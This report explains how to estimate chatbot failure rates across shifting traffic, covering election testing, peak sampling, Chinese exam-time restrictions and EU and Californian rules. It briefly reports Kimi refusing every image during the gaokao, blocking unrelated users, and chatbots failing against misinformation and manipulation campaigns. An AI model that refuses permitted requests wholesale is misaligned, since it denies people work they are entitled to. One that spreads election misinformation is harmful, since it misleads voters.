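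Results from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show that the mix of questions can affect some models' failure rates much more than others'. GPT-4o answered about 91% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 55% of a set of reading comprehension questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84%. If the reading questions rise from 10% to 90% of requests, GPT-4o's failure rate rises from about 13% to 41%, and Sonnet 4.5's from about 11% to 15%. The researchers had no usage logs, so they took their weights from the sizes of public datasets. They leave profiles that change over time to future work.

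The topic shares in a log are also estimates. Tunctürk and colleagues propose a range for each share, which is wider when the log is short. With 5 requests on a topic in a log of 1,000, and a weight of 2 for prior ignorance, the expected share lies between 0.5% and 0.7%. A company with millions of logged requests can ignore this error, but the range does not account for changes in what people ask after the log ends. *CS-WCP* (2026), a study of automated graders, also includes the uncertainty in group shares in its guarantees. It tests whether an audit with newly labelled examples can detect departures from the assumptions behind those guarantees.

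A change in the failure rate within a topic is a more serious problem. If the model starts to fail on 2% of sensitive requests in the peak, the true peak rate is 51 per 100,000, and the combined bound of 44 is too low. Like the combined bound, the method for "deployment-weighted scores" in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) allows the mix to change but assumes that the distribution of outcomes within each category stays as it was in the test.

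*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change in systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough. In one set of requests to a digital assistant, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75.3% when out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic. Correcting for the exact new mix restored that share to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

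New weights could not correct for a change in the outcomes for the same kinds of request. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with newly labelled examples restored accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of answers. At 10%, the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time in 2,000 checks.

A monitor that tracks only topic shares can miss even a change in those shares. The system in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) separately tracks topic shares, quality within each topic and the appearance of new topics. It compares topic shares using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes, and regroups the requests when the divergence exceeds 0.05 by default. The change from 0.5% to 2.5% in the invented example has a divergence of only about 0.005. The overall failure rate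 would more than quadruple without triggering a regrouping, because the divergence doesn't depend on how often each topic fails.

### Sharing evidence between topics

Rare topics often have too few tests for a useful bound of their own. Partial pooling uses evidence from other topics by treating the topics' failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which is estimated from all the tests. The fewer tests a topic has, the more its estimate moves from its own results towards the group average.

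In a simple version, the estimate for a topic with f failures in n tests is

(f + ν × μ) / (n + ν)

where μ is the group's average failure rate and ν is the number of tests that the group's evidence counts for. Suppose that μ is 1 in 1,000, ν is 1,000, and a topic has passed 100 tests. The pooled estimate is 1/1,100, or about 0.09%, whereas the topic's own 95% bound is about 3%. If the topic's true failure rate is 1%, it passes 100 tests about 37% of the time, and the pooled estimate is then eleven times too low.

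The estimate assumes that, before testing, the developer has no reason to expect one topic to differ from the rest. This is plausible for questions about two programming languages but much less so for recipes and suicidal thoughts. Pooling weeks instead of topics has the same weakness, because it moves the estimate for an election week towards that of ordinary weeks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool only related subjects and treat distant ones, such as coding and law, as independent. They leave the grouping to the assessor.

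Pooling can also raise an estimate. In the hazard-warning test, none of the three models failed on chemicals with a single warning, yet their pooled estimates for that group had upper ends between 7.6% and 13.7%. The upper end was higher for models that failed more on chemicals with several warnings. Tunctürk and colleagues note that these ranges reflect different starting assumptions and leave out sampling uncertainty, so a developer cannot use them in place of the upper confidence bounds in the weighted sum.

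### When an annual figure is enough

The annual rate is the right figure for total harm when every failure counts equally, regardless of date. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of requests times the failure rate. In the example, at one million requests a week, cutting failures by 10% in the 50 ordinary weeks prevents about 300 failures, while halving the failure rate in the two-week peak prevents about 260. A developer who focused on the most visible two weeks could therefore prevent fewer failures than one who made a small improvement that lasted all year.

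An annual mix also gives a fair basis for comparing models, because it applies the same weights to each. Testing one model in March and another in an election week would mainly measure the difference in traffic between those periods. Suppose a second model fails on 0.8% of sensitive requests and 2.5 in 100,000 other requests. Its annual rate is 7.1 per 100,000, slightly worse than the first model's 6.8, but its peak rate is 22 instead of 26. Either model can be better, depending on the use.

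Per-period figures can cause false alarms. If a model fails on one in 2,500 requests throughout the year and a tester checks 2,500 requests a month, the tester will find one failure a month on average. In about 63% of years, at least one month will have three or more by chance. A critic who picks the worst month after seeing the results will therefore often find a threefold "peak" even though the failure rate never changed.

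The main objection to an annual figure is that good weeks can offset bad ones. In the example, if the rate in ordinary weeks fell from 6.0 to 3.0 per 100,000, the peak rate could rise from 26 to about 101 without changing the annual rate. This might be acceptable for a minor formatting error, but more accurate answers in ordinary weeks do not help a voter sent to the wrong polling place on Election Day or a person who received an unsafe reply during a crisis. A bound for the fortnight is more appropriate for such failures, even though the fortnight contributes only 15% of the year's failures.

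A promise that the failure rate will stay below a limit on any date is even stricter. Sampling every day separately would take tens of millions of clean requests a year, so in practice the promise has to rely on topic bounds and on the assumption that failure rates within topics do not rise. The developer can test that assumption directly for an election, because it can choose the fortnight in advance, but it cannot do so for an unexpected war before the war begins.

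## Sampling and testing around expected and unexpected peaks

Developers can write and run election tests before the traffic changes, and Anthropic has published some details of how it does this.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published four weeks before the presidential election, describes two kinds of test. In the first, staff and outside experts asked Claude likely questions, such as where and how to vote, and noted whether it declined harmful requests. In the second, automated tests checked on a larger scale whether Claude treated candidates evenly, refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to make it produce misinformation. In its review of the year, Anthropic counted over a dozen rounds of the expert tests. It also ran daily tests of Claude's responses to false narratives during the American election period.

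The review gives neither the number of prompts nor any daily results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude's answers got worse as the election approached.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a later test, published in April, about six months before the midterms. It used 600 prompts: 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for help with campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or one failure in 600.

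If the prompts were a random sample from some set of requests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5% on Opus 4.7's failure rate for that set, since it had no failures. Sonnet 4.6's single failure would give a bound of about 0.8%. Anthropic says the prompts reflect how people talk to Claude about elections, but it does not say how it chose them or which dates they represent. Prompts written to resemble real conversations may be easier or harder than the real ones, and using more of them would not correct the difference. By contrast, the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues drew its prompts from real conversations and gave the dates of both samples.

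The mix of prompts also differs from ordinary election traffic. Half of the prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic found in 2024 that only a small proportion of election conversations broke its rules. If 99% of election requests are legitimate, the 300 harmful prompts add almost nothing to the evidence about typical traffic. Even if the prompts within each half are perfectly representative, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for a new mix then gives an upper bound on Opus 4.7's failure rate of 3 × 0.99/300, or about 1%.

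A response in this test is appropriate if it helps with a legitimate request or declines a harmful one. A model could pass while giving a wrong registration deadline, so the result is consistent with the many errors in voting information found in outside tests. Claude also did less well in multi-turn simulations of coordinated campaigns to manipulate opinion. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%, without the monitoring that Anthropic adds after release.

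### Dividing a test budget

A developer testing real traffic around an election has to decide how many tests to reserve for the peak. In the previous example, one twenty-sixth of the year's requests arrive during a two-week peak, and they fail at a rate of 26 per 100,000, compared with 6 per 100,000 in the other 50 weeks.

Proportional allocation gives each period the same share of tests as it has of traffic, so the peak gets 3.8%. The most precise estimate of the annual rate comes from Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives more tests to periods whose results vary more. If s_t is period t's share of the year's traffic, its share of the tests is

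s_t × √[F(t) × (1 − F(t))] / Σ_u s_u × √[F(u) × (1 − F(u))]

where the square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result and Σ_u sums over all periods. This standard deviation is about 1.6% in the peak and 0.8% in the rest of the year, so the peak gets 7.7% of the tests.

Equal allocation puts half of the tests in the peak, so both periods get the same bound if neither has any failures. The table shows the bounds for 30,000 tests divided in each of these ways. The bounds assume the median number of failures in the peak, which is zero for the first two rows and four for the last.

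| Allocation | Tests in the peak | Typical 95% bound for the peak, per 100,000 | Standard error of the annual rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,154 | 260 | 4.7 |
| Neyman | 2,306 | 130 | 4.7 |
| Equal | 15,000 | 61 | 6.1 |

Neyman allocation barely improves the annual estimate, reaching the same precision with about 4% fewer tests. The developer must also guess the failure rates in advance, and one who expects the same rate in both periods ends up with proportional allocation. Compared with proportional allocation, equal allocation makes the annual estimate about 28% less precise but reduces the typical peak bound by more than three-quarters.

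"Equal precision" can also mean the same standard error in each period. That would put 81% of the tests in the peak, because results vary more where failures are more common. If the developer wants the same percentage error in each period, only 19% of the tests would go there, because a higher failure rate takes fewer tests to estimate within a given percentage.

Dividing the tests by topic improves the annual estimate much more. The sensitive topic in the example makes up 0.58% of the year's requests but has a failure rate of 1%, compared with 1 in 100,000 for everything else. Neyman allocation gives the sensitive topic about 15% of the tests and lowers the standard error of the annual rate to 2.1 per 100,000. Proportional sampling would need nearly five times as many tests to match this. But the developer has to identify the sensitive requests before testing, and any that the classifier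 misses stay in the other group and raise its failure rate.

The same approach works within the peak. If the developer tests 1,000 sensitive requests from those two weeks, the standard error of their contribution to the peak rate is about 8 per 100,000. Testing 15,000 random requests from the peak would give a standard error of 13 per 100,000 for the whole peak rate. The targeted tests also show directly whether the model has started to fail more often on the sensitive topic, although the developer still needs to test some requests on other topics.

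### Reweighting an oversampled peak

A developer who oversamples the peak must correct for this when estimating the annual rate. Let f_t be the number of failures in n_t tests from period t. The estimate is

Σ_t s_t × f_t / n_t

Take four failures in 15,000 peak tests and one in 15,000 tests from the rest of the year. Simply pooling them gives 5 in 30,000, or about 17 per 100,000, two and a half times the true annual rate of 6.8. The weighted calculation is

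(1/26) × (4/15,000) + (25/26) × (1/15,000) ≈ 7.4 per 100,000

Each failure from the ordinary weeks counts 25 times as much as one from the peak, because it represents 25 times as much traffic.

The Clopper–Pearson formula cannot be applied directly to the five failures because it assumes that all tests are equally representative of the year. One valid approach is to compute a 97.5% bound for each period and weight the two bounds by traffic, which gives an annual bound of about 38 per 100,000. A random sample of 30,000 requests from the year would typically contain two failures and give an annual bound of 21 per 100,000, so improving the peak bound in this way worsens the annual one.

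The weights depend on actual traffic volume. If traffic doubled during the peak, the peak's share of the year's requests would be 4/54, and the same test results would give an annual estimate of 8.1 instead of 7.4. A developer can plan the allocation from a forecast but should calculate the final weights from the logs.

### Preparing for events without a known date

A developer can prepare tests by type of event, such as an attack, a war or a drug recall. Some standards apply whatever the facts turn out to be. For example, a model should not confirm the location of footage it cannot verify, and should say when its information may be out of date. Anthropic did some scenario planning for election abuse in 2024 but acknowledged that it could not anticipate every use.

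Anthropic's 2026 update includes a test that does not require knowing the correct answers. Staff wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings, and checked whether Claude searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. A developer could run a similar test on questions about an imaginary earthquake or snap election. It would measure only whether the model searches, and a search can return false or outdated reports.

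If Claude always treated the three wordings of a question alike, the effective sample size would be about 200, and the difference between the two models would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The observed 3-point gap could then easily be due to chance.

Before an event, the developer does not know what share of requests it will generate or which facts people will ask about. If the event takes a share w of traffic and the failure rate on everything else is at most U, then

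F(t) ≤ w × p + (1 − w) × U

where p is the failure rate on the event. Prepared prompts may suggest a value for p, but they cannot bound it because they did not come from the event's traffic. Without further assumptions, p could be as high as 1. After the event begins, 300 randomly chosen requests about it with no failures would bound p at 1%. The table uses a U of 1 in 10,000.

| Event's share of traffic | Highest overall failure rate before sampling, per 10,000 | Bound after 300 clean tests on the event, per 10,000 |
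|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 2 |
| 5% | 501 | 6 |
| 30% | 3,001 | 31 |

The last row is close to the share of Grok's posts in DFRLab's four-day sample that were about the Israel-Iran war. Before an event, a developer can therefore report how the model did on the prepared prompts and give a bound that depends on assumed values of w and p. The developer can calculate a numerical bound on the event's actual failure rate only after sampling real requests about it.

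A sample spread evenly over the year would include too few requests about any one event. Thirty thousand tests a year amount to 82 a day, or 247 over a three-day event. If 5% of requests concern the event, only about 12 of those tests will cover it, and even if all 12 pass, the failure rate could be as high as 22%. A developer who reserves 3,000 of the 30,000 tests could give ten such events 300 tests each. The reserve would make the annual estimate about 5% less precise.

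The developer should decide when to use the reserve based on topic shares or the news. If complaints about bad answers trigger the extra sampling, the developer should not count those complaints as random test results, because it already knew they were failures. The developer also needs to save the original replies from the first hours, before corrections appear, so that graders can judge them once the facts are clear.

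### Restrictions during China's entrance exam

A company can also change its service during a peak, as Chinese chatbot companies do for the gaokao, the national university entrance exam in June. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that companies had disabled functions such as picture recognition in popular chatbots. They wanted to stop candidates from photographing a question and getting the answer.

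According to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026), in 2025 ByteDance's Doubao rejected exam questions but still identified landscape photographs, while Moonshot's Kimi refused every image. Kimi's restriction therefore affected people whose pictures had nothing to do with school.

The companies repeated the policy in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reported that they would block photo-based answers only during exam hours and leave everyday questions unaffected. 伍 and 霍 (2026), in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑*, tested the block for Southern Metropolis Daily outside a school in Shenzhen on 7 June. At 8:30 a.m., they sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock exam paper from two phones. One phone showed a message that the function was closed for the exam, and the other that the image was unsuitable and the upload had failed. After the exam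 began, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the paper.

These few attempts confirm that the restrictions existed but cannot show how often they worked. Doubao's two messages also show that a deliberate restriction could look like a technical fault in an outside test.

*AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) cites the law scholar Xie Yongjiang's argument that AI could greatly magnify even a small loophole in exam security. Some Chinese internet users doubted the need for AI restrictions, since exam halls already ban phones and use signal jammers. If those controls work, nearly everyone who encounters the restrictions is not taking the exam, including younger pupils doing homework.

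The restriction's effect on the failure rate depends on how a tester counts refusals. Suppose photographed questions make up 20% of requests in exam hours, with 2% of the answers wrong, and other requests fail 5 times in 10,000. The overall rate is then 44 in 10,000. If the company blocks photographed questions and the tester does not count refusals as failures, the rate falls to 4 in 10,000. If the tester counts every refusal to someone not taking the exam as a failure, and none of the senders are taking it, the rate rises to about 20%. Anyone publishing a failure rate for exam week therefore needs to state how they counted refusals and whether they included the hours when the restriction applied.

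### European and Californian rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act places additional duties on very large online platforms and search engines. Under the act, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) treat elections as a separate period of risk. They recommend having election safeguards in place at least one to six months before the electoral period and keeping them for at least a month afterwards.

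The Commission recommends that companies run election-focused tests on generative AI before release, measure the factual accuracy of its election answers, and monitor it continually. They should also agree on an incident procedure and test it in advance. After the vote, they should assess whether they met their own performance targets before, during and after it. The guidelines specify neither a maximum failure rate nor a sample size.

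A company could monitor the whole recommended period and still report an average that hides the peak. In the running example, the average would be about 9.7 failures per 100,000 over a period from one month before the two-week peak to one month after it. Starting six months before the peak would lower the average to about 7.2, close to the annual rate of 6.8 and far below the peak's 26. The Commission asks for the distribution as well as the average for some measures, such as the response time to content that users flag. Weekly failure rates would give similar detail for chatbot answers.

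ChatGPT is the first chatbot to come under these additional duties. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported on 31 August that the Commission had classified it as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, a deadline that had not passed as of early December 2026. Providers without this designation can follow the election guidelines voluntarily.

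The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the law's text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), services report their monthly users as an average over the past six months. A homework chatbot with 50 million users in each of four term months and 30 million in each of two summer months would average 43.3 million, which is below the threshold even though it exceeded 45 million in four of the six months.

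The Act has a separate mechanism for crises, which can cover unexpected events. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* explains that a crisis requires extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large services to assess their contribution to the crisis, take measures and report back. The companies choose the measures, which may last up to three months. The text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* allows an extension of up to three more months.

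The mechanism could lead to tests during a long war, but it may start too late to catch the first rush of questions. Most of Grok's mentions of Factnameh between the start of the Iran war and the ceasefire came in the first two days. A company would need its own sampling plan to cover those days. The Act also provides for voluntary crisis protocols prepared in advance, and the European Commission says it is preparing a protocol for incidents and crises.

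California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, uses a calendar year instead. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and publish details of how they do this, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many such referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year (ETO AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025).

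An annual total of referrals does not show when they happened, and it leaves out people whose messages the chatbot failed to recognise. If a chatbot received 10,000 messages that required a referral and recognised 80% of them, the total would be 8,000. If it received 12,000 such messages the next year and recognised only 60%, the total would fall to 7,200, while missed messages would rise from 2,000 to 4,800.
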